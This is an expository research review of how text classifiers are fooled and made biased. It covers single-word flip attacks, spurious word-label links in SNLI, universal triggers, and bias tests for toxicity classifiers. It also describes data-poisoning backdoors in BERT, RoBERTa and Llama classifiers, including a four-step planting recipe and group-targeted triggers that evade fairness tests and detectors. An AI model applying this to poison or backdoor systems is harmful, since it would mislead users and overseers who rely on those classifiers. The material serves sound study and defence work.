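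These values of ρ also come from training texts, on which a classifier tends to be more confident. On film reviews the classifier had not seen, the estimate fell from 86.4% to 77.2%. The second figure is more relevant to a classifier in use.

### From strong words to an attack

κ and ρ ignore meaning and fluency. A flip counts even if the new sentence is gibberish or has a different correct label, so neither number is a rate of genuine errors. SP-Attack adds some checks. It takes the 50 words with the highest κ and places each of them at every position in a sentence, which gives 1,600 candidates for a 32-word review. It then tests candidates in random order until it has found 50 that flip the prediction or has none left.

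Among the successful candidates, the attack chooses the one with the highest value of

3 × similarity − 20 × (new perplexity / old perplexity).

The similarity compares the embeddings of the two sentences. The perplexity is high when a language model gives a sentence's words low probability. Fluency has much more weight in this formula, because raising the perplexity ratio from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers the score by 2 points, while raising the similarity from 0.8 to 1.0 raises it by only 0.6. An attack counts as successful only if the similarity is above 0.8.

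SP-Attack flipped between 82% and 94% of the correctly classified texts on the four tasks. It did better than CLARE on film reviews and hate speech, even though CLARE could change several words. On a smaller relative of BERT, its success rates ranged from 73% to 94%. The table may understate how often CLARE can succeed by changing one word, because it counts ordinary CLARE successes that happened to need only one change, not the results of a search limited to one-word changes.

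The attack needs about 470 queries per film review, compared with 1,460 for CLARE, but only after someone has computed κ. Estimating κ on 1,000 reviews takes about 12 million queries and access to the model's gradients, so it would take roughly 12,000 attacks to use fewer queries overall than CLARE. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it to people who see only the classifier's outputs. Defenders can also retrain a classifier on sentences from the attack, a method the paper calls SP-Defense.

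### Did the altered sentences keep their labels?

Xu and colleagues took 100 news texts and 100 film reviews for which SP-Attack, CLARE and TextFooler had all flipped the classifier's prediction. For each example, two paid raters read the altered sentence and said whether it belonged to a given label. Their answers agreed with the original label 87% of the time on news and 93% on reviews for SP-Attack, 82% and 83% for CLARE, and 80% and 69% for TextFooler.

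The 93% figure is surprisingly high for an attack that uses words like "never", and it is probably an overestimate, because readers tend to agree when they are given a label and asked whether it fits. When Dyrmishi and colleagues let readers choose the label, the answers for CLARE were little better than chance. Their study also used different texts and a different target model, so the question format cannot explain the whole gap. They found no relation between the number of changed words and how often readers kept the original label, so limiting an attack to one word does not by itself ensure that readers will keep that label.

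One-word changes are especially risky when the label depends on a precise claim. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that replaces or deletes words in news articles, rumours and factual claims. More than a third of its successes needed only one substitution. Human raters judged a sample from the fact-checking task, where the attack had flipped nearly every prediction. They found that 7% of the altered texts kept their original meaning, 63% had changed it and 30% made no sense. Almost all of the sample came from attacks on one model, for which the average automatic similarity score on this task was 0.84 out of 1. SP-Attack's filter uses a different similarity score, but this result is a good reason to have human readers check the texts whenever such a score is used.

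### Larger classifiers

Xu and colleagues tested only BERT and two similar models, a limitation they acknowledge. Lei Xu's doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers* (2023), also reports weaknesses in classifiers that prompt a language model, but the published values of κ and ρ do not cover large models.

The effect of model size has varied in other attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They then added ten tokens to the end of each text, using the gradient to choose the tokens separately for each one. On film reviews, the attack flipped almost every prediction of the smallest model but fewer than 20% of those of a model with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124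 million, and size made no difference in a task that compares the lengths of two words.

Attacks that change words or characters have also worked better on some larger models. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) found them up to 27% more successful against classifiers built on Google's Gemma than against BERT. There is little evidence on single-word changes in commercial models. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), replacing an action verb caused sentiment errors in 5 of 7 cases for GPT-4o and 5 of 8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while swaps such as "gorgeous" for "stunning" caused none. These samples are tiny, and much stronger models have since replaced both.

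Comparing a large model's accuracy before and after a change can miss flipped predictions, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant context flips individual predictions in ways that overall accuracy hides. κ avoids this problem because it tracks each correctly classified sentence separately. Computing its exact value requires only predicted labels, so in principle anyone could measure it for a commercial model. The obstacle is computing time. If it grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exhaustive film-review test that took 115 hours for BERT would take nearly 15,000 hours on the same chip for a model with 14 billion parameters, and the early-stopping estimate would still take about 300.

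## How training data teaches a classifier to obey a phrase

Xu and colleagues found that "Linux" could flip about half of a news classifier's correct predictions, and "nobody" made one inference model label almost every entailment pair as a contradiction. The usual explanation is that such words appeared mostly with one label in the training data, so the classifier learned to treat them as evidence for that label. This explanation has good support, although embeddings and architecture also matter. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a correlation between a word or phrase and a label to the training data.

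### Words that give away the answer

These correlations arose in SNLI without anyone intending them. Crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label. But it was right 67% of the time, compared with 34.3% for that baseline.

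The workers had apparently saved effort by reusing a few tricks. To write a false statement about a photo of people doing something, a worker could say that they were sleeping. Many photos showed dogs, so "cat" became a sign of contradiction. Workers added a plausible detail to hypotheses that might be true, often with words like "sad" or "favorite". They used more general words in true hypotheses, such as "animal" for a dog. The instructions probably encouraged this, because the sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors".

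This rewards a model for ignoring the premise, even though it doesn't make any single label wrong. Gururangan and colleagues retrained the two model designs that Wallace and colleagues later used to find their SNLI triggers. Both scored about 92% on the test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, but about 70% on the rest.

### Measuring the link between a word and a label

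Gururangan and colleagues found the telltale words with pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ].

PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's share among texts with the word and its share among all texts. It is zero if the word has no link with the label. However, PMI ignores how often a word occurs, so a word that occurs once gets the highest possible score for its label. To stop rare words from topping the list, the researchers added 100 to every count.

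Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a z-test instead, which takes the number of texts into account. If n texts contain the word, a share p̂ of them have the label, and the expected share is p₀, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Suppose half of all texts are negative and a word appears in 400 texts, 240 of them negative. The observed share is 0.6, the expected share is 0.5, and the square root is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so z is 0.1/0.025 = 4. The table compares this word with three others. Its PMI values use natural logarithms and no added counts.

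| Texts with the word | Negative texts | Share negative | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 0.18 | 4.0 |
| 1,600 | 960 | 60% | 0.18 | 8.0 |

PMI ranks the rarest word first, although an unbiased word that appears in five texts has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing only in negative ones. The z-test ranks the rarest word well below the two common words with a modest skew.

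A z of 4 would be convincing for a word chosen in advance, but less so for one picked from a whole vocabulary. Among 28,000 unbiased words, about one would reach 4 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a stricter threshold of roughly 5 to SNLI. A great many words still passed, including very common ones that a PMI ranking would miss. "For" and "to" had the strongest links with neutral hypotheses, and "there" had the strongest link with entailment.

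Models pick up some of these weaker links too. Gardner and colleagues gave a small relative of BERT single-word inputs, leaving either the premise or the hypothesis empty. The model's average entailment probability was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for entailment than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very different from real ones, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the words matter in a full sentence.

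In their account, the skew arises because texts are rejected unevenly. Suppose a word appears equally often in negative and positive texts, but the people who write or collect the data reject a fraction r of the positive texts that contain it. For every negative text with the word, 1 − r positive ones remain, so the negative share is 1/(2 − r). If r is one third, the share is 0.6, as in the table. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 0.6 and only makes the skew easier to detect.

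Gardner and colleagues also argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every link between a single word and a label is spurious. Even the link between "amazing" and a positive film review would count, because the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. This standard is reasonable for testing whether a model understands language, but too strict for most practical purposes. "Amazing" is some evidence that a reviewer liked the film, and Gardner and colleagues accept that using it helps a classifier's accuracy.

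Removing the correlations is harder than finding them. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" creates a new correlation, because the word is then left mostly in entailment and neutral pairs. Editing texts can fail in a similar way. Gardner and colleagues examined a set of edited film reviews in which every edit reversed the sentiment, and the words were as strongly skewed as before. This is expected, because a word that was 60% negative becomes 60% positive if it stays in the text while every label flips. Training on the original and edited reviews together would balance it. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, where the edits changed the answer a little under half the time for a typical word, almost all the skew disappeared.

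### Do triggers match the word statistics?

Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their PMI with each label, then checked where the triggers from their search ranked. Of the 30 triggers listed, 23 were in the top 5% of words for the label they push the classifier towards, and "nobody" ranked first for contradiction. The clearest exceptions, "conspicuous", "adoptive" and "environments", were all in the bottom third.

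Five of the seven triggers outside the top 5% came from the search for words that push a model towards entailment, and that search hardly worked. It returns its best candidates even when none of them works well, so these exceptions are weak evidence against the explanation.

The researchers also tested the reverse by taking entailment pairs and adding words with a high PMI for contradiction. One model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". The drop with "tv" is much better evidence than the drop with "no" that the model relies on word statistics, because "no", unlike "tv", can make a true hypothesis false.

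These results show that the model is sensitive to words with skewed labels, but they do not prove that the skew caused the sensitivity. "Nobody" is common in contradictions because of what it means, and a model that handles negation crudely might react to it regardless of how often it appeared with each label in training. The top 5% contains around 1,400 words, and it is unknown how many would work as triggers.

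Word statistics explain less in question answering. Wallace and colleagues built 20 triggers for each type of question by surrounding a chosen answer with words that often appear next to answers of that type. The best trigger for each type made a model give the chosen answer for 0% to 29% of questions, compared with 32% to 48% for triggers from the gradient search.

A more direct test is to change the training data and see whether the triggers still work. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, took triggers found on an older model and tried them on ELECTRA-small, a compact model with the same architecture as BERT. They then trained ELECTRA-small briefly on 6,000 further SNLI pairs. Half had a trigger in front of the hypothesis, with the triggers spread evenly across the three labels. The table gives ELECTRA-small's accuracy in percent.

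| Added word | Further training | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 90.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| Random word | No | 71.2 | 84.0 | 91.6 |
| Trigger | No | 25.8 | 25.8 | 83.6 |
| None | Yes | 88.9 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| Trigger | Yes | 90.1 | 87.5 | 92.0 |

The triggers had very skewed labels in the original data. For example, 96% of the hypotheses with "nobody" were contradictions and every one with "joyously" was neutral, while the most common label for random words made up 38% to 62%. The triggers stopped working once the model was trained on examples of them with all three labels.

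This fits the view that the errors came from the data and the model could do better. But Verma and Agarwal put the triggers in the same position in training and testing, so the model may have learned to skip an odd first word, as Jia and Liang's retrained program learned to ignore the last sentence. Testing high-PMI words that were absent from the extra training would help show which explanation is right.

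Word statistics may also explain why contradictions are so hard to flip. Verma and Agarwal suggest that contradictions already contain many words that signal contradiction, such as "sleeping", and an attacker who can only add words cannot remove them. Wallace and colleagues suspect that triggers meant to push predictions towards entailment fail because models associate entailment with a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words, and one fixed trigger cannot match every premise. Gururangan and colleagues found this association in the data, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

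### Embeddings, architecture and wrong labels

Many classifiers start with embeddings pretrained on a large collection of text, so some of the classifiers' weaknesses may come from the embeddings. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues tested this by combining three small architectures with different embeddings. The LSTM reads words in order, the CNN looks for short runs of words, and the self-attention model represents each word by comparing it with all the others. The researchers froze the pretrained embeddings so that the classifier's own training data could not change them.

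The table shows the percentage of positive Yelp reviews that each classifier labelled negative after a three-word trigger from Wallace and colleagues' search was added. GloVe and FastText give each word one fixed embedding, while BERT's embeddings depend on context.

| Embeddings | LSTM | CNN | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 55 | 100 | 15 |
| GloVe | 81 | 91 | 97 |
| FastText | 58 | 100 | 98 |
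| BERT | 16 | 24 | 10 |

All twelve classifiers learned from the same reviews, so word statistics in those reviews cannot explain why some were easier to attack than others. Pretrained word embeddings made the self-attention model far more vulnerable, while BERT embeddings made every architecture less vulnerable. Architecture also matters, since the CNN was easy to attack whichever embeddings it used, except BERT's. The low figures for BERT may be partly because the search for adversarial phrases works less well on it.

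Triggers also transferred better between Yelp classifiers with the same embeddings. A trigger found on the LSTM with FastText was 80% as successful against a CNN with FastText as the CNN's own trigger. It was only 20% as successful against an LSTM with GloVe as that LSTM's own trigger. But on short film reviews, triggers transferred between FastText and GloVe with little loss. Li and colleagues note that Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, that architecture matters more than embeddings, but that study altered each text separately and did not use universal triggers.

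Li and colleagues also argue that self-attention protects a model against skewed words. Adding any of the five words with the highest PMI flipped none of that model's predictions on film reviews. With each word added, the LSTM made errors on 10% to 20% of reviews and the CNN on 10% to 50%. This evidence is thin because the counts include reviews that a classifier would have mislabelled without the added word, so a figure of 10% or 20% may show little effect from the word itself.

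Wrong labels are another possible cause. Suppose a word appears in 400 texts, of which 200 are truly negative, and labellers mistakenly mark 40 of the others as negative. The count is again 240 and z is again 4, so the test gives the same result for biased labelling as for biased writing. Mistakes that are equally likely in both directions instead move z closer to zero. If labellers flip 10% of labels at random, the negative share of a word's texts drops from 60% to 58%, and z falls from 4 to 3.2.

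To separate these causes, researchers need to vary one at a time. They could insert a meaningless word into training texts so that 50%, 60% or 90% of its occurrences are labelled "negative", then train several architectures on each version, with and without pretrained embeddings. In some runs they would create the skew by choosing which correctly labelled texts receive the word, and in others by changing labels. They would then add the word to new texts and count the flipped predictions. If flips increased with the skew in every set-up, the data would be the main cause. If a word with balanced labels still flipped predictions, but only with certain embeddings, the embeddings would be responsible.

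### Planting a correlation on purpose

Research on backdoors already contains part of this experiment. A typical attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a phrase and a target label.
2. The attacker inserts the phrase into a small share of the training texts and changes their labels to the target.
3. Someone else trains a classifier on the data, and it learns that the phrase predicts the label.
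4. The attacker adds the phrase to a new text to get the target label. Texts without the phrase get ordinary predictions, so normal accuracy tests reveal little.

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, used this method to make sentiment classifiers respond negatively to praise for male actors. They inserted "He is a strong actor" into film reviews and labelled those reviews negative. In other runs, they replaced "strong" with a synonym. The table shows the percentage of positive reviews that each classifier labelled negative after the researchers added "He is a powerful actor". RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT, and Doc2Vec is an older method that represents a document as one list of numbers.

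| Training reviews altered | BERT | RoBERTa | LSTM | Doc2Vec with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 42 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 3% of the reviews altered, BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 91.1% to 90.6%, and RoBERTa's from 92.8% to 92.0%. But the attack does not always work. On a dataset of single sentences from reviews, the LSTM never responded to the phrase, even with 15% of the data altered.

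Almost all the published success rates are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that Yavuz and Gursoy measured them on about 33 reviews. This sample is enough to show that the backdoor works, but small differences between the rates mean little.

It is less clear that the classifiers learned a bias against male actors. BERT often responded just as strongly to adjectives it had not seen in the inserted sentence, such as "robust". It may have learned the idea, or only the sentence pattern "He is a ... actor". When a program paraphrased the reviews, BERT's rate fell to between 5% and 13% for the versions with at least 3% of the data altered. The paper reports no comparison with the same sentence about a woman, the obvious test for gender bias.

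Pretrained embeddings can spread a planted link between a phrase and a label to other phrases. In *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* (2022), a BERT news classifier with a backdoor for "james bond" responded to that phrase in 97% of texts and to "jonathan bonds" in 91%, although "jonathan bonds" never appeared in the training data. The training data created the backdoor, and it spread to "jonathan bonds" because the two phrases have similar embeddings.

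A backdoor can also work when the training labels are correct. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) altered only texts that already had the target label, using a language model to work in natural-sounding words such as "just", "really" and "even". This strengthened the link between many such words and the label. With 1% of the training data altered, adding these words to negative film reviews made BERT label 62.8% of them positive, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews did not fall.

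Some of those flips may not be due to the backdoor. The attack can change up to about a third of a text's words, and people judged that it preserved the label in only 78% of cases. Testing the same edited reviews on a classifier without a backdoor would show how much the planted correlations contributed.

### A phrase that works on one group's texts

An attacker can also make a phrase work only on texts about a particular group. In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) did this to a toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa, so that it would label toxic comments about Jewish people as harmless if they contained the phrase.

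When the researchers inserted the phrase only into comments about Jewish people and labelled those comments harmless, it worked on 97.6% of comments about the target group but also on 97.4% of other comments. The classifier could predict the planted label from the phrase alone, without learning anything about the group. The researchers therefore also inserted the phrase into comments about other people and left those labels unchanged. This reduced the success rate on other comments to 24.4%, but it also reduced the rate on the target group to 79.5%. Choosing a better phrase with a HotFlip-style search on a substitute model raised the target group's rate to 91.1% and lowered the rate on other comments to 21.8%.

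On comments without the phrase, the attacked classifier was 88.4% accurate, compared with 89.3% for a clean classifier. Its accuracy gap between the groups was 3.2 points, barely more than the clean classifier's 2.7. On comments with the phrase, the gap was 45.5 points. A fairness test would therefore not reveal the problem if none of its comments contained the phrase, however many it used. The attack altered 15% of the training data, which is a lot for an outsider to tamper with. It also worked on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3, although the researchers trained only the final layer, which assigns the label.

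### Detecting planted phrases

A defender who has the model but not its training data can try to reconstruct the phrase. *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* uses the same kind of gradient search that an attacker would use. For each label, it looks for one or two words that push clean texts towards that label, using only 50 texts per label. If the best phrases for one label work far better than those for the others, it reports a backdoor.

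The method caught 52 of 53 models with backdoors. Its published precision of 0.946 implies about three false alarms among only 11 clean models. If the same rate held in a collection where 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, there would be about 27 false alarms for every backdoor it caught. The actual rate could be much lower, because the false alarms came from models trained on one dataset of offensive tweets. Putting two insults in front of almost any tweet made these models call it offensive, and no phrase worked nearly as well at making them call offensive tweets harmless. The search had found a trigger that the models learned from data nobody had tampered with, and someone has to inspect the words to tell such a trigger from a planted one.

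Long phrases are harder to reconstruct. When the trigger was a whole sentence of 6 to 14 words, the method detected only 3 of 9 backdoors, probably because the models did not depend on any one or two of the words.

Backdoor phrases that work on only one group are even harder to detect. Xue and colleagues tested two other reconstruction methods on 50 clean models and 50 with their backdoor. The methods found only 6 and 9 of the backdoors, and their overall accuracies were 54% and 58%, compared with 97% and 99% for a backdoor that works on everyone. A search over texts from all groups looks for a phrase that changes the classifier's prediction for most of them, and this backdoor has no such phrase. Running the search separately for each group raised accuracy to 70% in a small test of 20 models, but the defender has to guess which groupings to check.

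A defender with access to the training data can use the z-test instead. Gupta and colleagues deleted every word with a z-score above 3 for any label before training. On film reviews with 5% of the data altered, this reduced the success of their own attack only from 66.2% to 56.7%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by about one point. Deleting these words worked better against an attack that uses an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, reducing its success from 49.9% to 33.9%. The test does not distinguish planted correlations from natural ones, so this defense removes useful sentiment words along with the attacker's.

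## Phrase sets that reveal unequal treatment of groups

A classifier can learn to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, just as it can learn to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. The link can form without anyone planting it, and an ordinary accuracy test can easily miss it because only a small share of comments mention any one group. Researchers look for such links with sets of short texts that use the same wording and change only the group mentioned.

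Researchers build a phrase set by writing sentence templates with a gap, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]", and filling the gap with every term on a list of identity terms or names. They label the first template harmless and the second toxic in advance, whichever group fills the gap. Then they choose a measure of how much the classifier's results vary between terms. A hundred templates and fifty terms give 5,000 labelled texts with little effort. The texts for two groups differ only in the term, so any difference between their error rates must come from the term.

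### False alarms around the word "gay"

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes such a test. The team built it at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, after early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man". The classifiers were trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable in a way that would probably make people leave the discussion.

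The researchers counted how often 51 identity terms occurred in the toxic comments and in all comments. The last column of the table estimates how many of the comments with each term were toxic. These estimates assume that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test comments from the same collection.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
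|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The word "gay" was therefore a useful clue to toxicity, and the training data had too few harmless comments containing it for the classifier to learn when the word was harmless.

The test set has 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, with about 50 identity terms. One of its measures is the false positive equality difference. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The measure takes the rate for the whole test set, finds its distance from the rate for each term t, and adds up the distances:

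false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

Here is an example with three terms:

| Term | Harmless texts | Flagged | FPR | Distance from the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | Sum: 0.25 |

A parallel measure does the same for the toxic texts that the classifier misses. Both measures can mislead. Term C adds to the sum even though the classifier makes fewer mistakes on it than on the others. A classifier that flagged every harmless text would get the best possible score, zero, because its false positive rate would be 1 for every term. The sum also tends to grow with the number of terms, and it depends on the threshold for flagging a text.

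To weaken the link between the terms and toxicity, Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts from Wikipedia articles until each over-represented term was toxic about as often as comments in general. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. Judging by the figures above, about 640 training comments contained "gay", and about 370 of those were toxic. Lowering the toxic share to 9.6% would take about 3,200 more harmless texts, so most of the 4,620 added texts were probably for this one word. When the researchers checked 1,000 of the added texts, 99.5% were harmless.

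The researchers trained three versions of the classifier ten times each. The control version received 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles to test whether extra data alone would help. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

| Measure | Original | Random texts added | Harmless texts with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances for harmless texts flagged | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
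| Sum of distances for toxic texts missed | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

With about 50 terms, the sum for a single model cannot exceed about 50, so the published sums are probably totals over the ten training runs. If so, the average distance per term fell from about 0.15 to about 0.11. There was almost no loss of accuracy, and the control shows that the improvement came from the choice of texts, but most of the variation remained.

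Dixon and colleagues also point out that the harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, the bias suppresses discussion of gay people. If moderators review all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, the same bias gets comments about gay people published sooner.

### Measuring bias in the scores

Many sites rank comments by score instead of applying a threshold, so Dixon and colleagues also proposed a measure called pinned AUC. Pinned AUC for "gay" is the AUC on a mix of the texts that contain the word and an equally large sample of the whole test set. It is low if harmless texts with "gay" score higher than toxic texts about other people.

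Pinned AUC is flawed because it depends on the mix of sentences in the test set as well as on the classifier. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed this with the first version of Perspective in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*. When they deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template set, the same classifier's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if it had become less biased.

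Pinned AUC changes because it averages over pairs of one harmless and one toxic text, and the deletion reduces the share of pairs that reveal unequal treatment. Those pairs match a harmless text about the group with a toxic text from the general sample. They make up a quarter of all pairs in balanced data, but only 6 in 35, or 17%, after the deletion leaves a third of the group's texts harmless. Real data are rarely balanced. In a collection of online comments that Jigsaw labelled later, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality.

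Borkan and colleagues' *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) presents the replacement, which calculates a separate AUC for each kind of pair. The table compares the first version of Perspective with the sixth, for which Jigsaw had used Dixon and colleagues' remedy.

| Pairs compared | "homosexual", version 1 | "homosexual", version 6 | "gay", version 1 | "gay", version 6 |
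|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and toxic texts with the term | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Harmless texts with the term, toxic texts without it | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Toxic texts with the term, harmless texts without it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first version could tell toxic sentences with "homosexual" from harmless ones, but it scored all sentences with the word so high that the harmless ones usually outranked toxic sentences without it. The sixth version made this mistake much less often. However, it gave a harmless sentence with "gay" a higher score than a harmless sentence without it about 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the first version. The remedy had reduced the difference in scores enough to prevent many errors, but had not eliminated it.

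Borkan and colleagues then collected 1.8 million real comments and had crowd workers label 450,000 of them with the groups they mentioned. A comment about "same-sex marriage" therefore counted as mentioning a group even if it contained no listed term. The classifiers showed more bias on these comments than on the templates, but largely against the same groups. The sixth version was better than the first mainly on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most training text, and there was little change across comments of all lengths. Even on short comments, results did not improve for some groups, such as black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless texts.

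### Exchanging names in real comments

Researchers can also use real sentences and change only a name. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four collections, drawn from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures. The method needs no labels, because it measures only whether the model's scores change.

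A toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. When different names were substituted into the same comment, the gap between the highest and lowest toxicity scores averaged 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a sentiment classifier, the average gap was 0.36 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. These gaps depend partly on the number of names tested, since adding a name can widen a gap but never narrow it. The standard deviation of scores across names was much smaller, at about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07 to 0.08 for sentiment.

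Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured how often the toxicity labels changed. They compared the set of comments flagged with the original pronoun, A, with the set flagged after the swap, B, using the Jaccard distance:

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a classifier flags 10 comments before the swap and 10 after it, and 8 comments are in both sets, it has flagged 12 different comments in total. The distance between the sets is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33, so a third of those 12 comments changed labels. In the experiment, the average distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. A difference of a few hundredths in the score can therefore change the labels of comments near the threshold.

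Swapping assumes that the score should stay the same, but with names this is sometimes false. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should get very different sentiment scores. They argue that such cases matter less in an average over many varied comments. This argument is reasonable for comments like "I saw him yesterday", but a list of controversial people makes the problem worse because their names often carry some judgement.

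### Testing what is said about a group

The templates described so far mostly test simple praise and abuse. To find out which kinds of sentence cause errors, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 staff members at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and wrote the 29 tests in *HateCheck*. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

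Most of the 3,728 texts come from templates that cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the text, along with others from the same template. This makes the labels much more reliable than those of most hate-speech datasets.

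The table shows the percentage of texts that each of four systems labelled correctly. Two are BERT classifiers, one trained on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000, and two are commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja.

| Kind of text | Correct label | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred ("I hate [group]") | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
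| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Hateful slurs | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Counter-speech is a reply that objects to hate, and a reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. Perspective caught nearly all the explicit hate but also flagged most replies that condemned it. SiftNinja's high scores on harmless text mean little, because it labelled almost everything harmless.

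When texts differed only in the group they mentioned, the BERT classifier trained on the smaller dataset was right 34.9% of the time for women and 69% to 74% of the time for every other group. The BERT classifier trained on the other dataset was least accurate on texts mentioning disabled people, at 37.1%. The two classifiers have the same architecture, so their training data probably explain much of the difference.

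Perspective's accuracy was nearly the same for all seven groups, between 79.6% and 80.8%. But counter-speech and reclaimed slurs come disproportionately from people targeted by hate speech, so a service that flags such language can burden those people more, even if its error rates are the same whichever group a sentence mentions.

### Moderation services from 2024 to 2026

Hartmann and colleagues combined several of these methods in their 2024 audit of five commercial services. They used pinned AUC to compare groups, which was defensible because they had balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group. They also replaced group names with those of a majority group in 25,738 sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates and in 9,190 real posts.

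Terms for LGBTQ people raised the hate score on every service and in both kinds of text. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latin American people mostly got slightly lower scores than "white". Amazon's service showed the largest shifts, for terms for Muslim and Jewish people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

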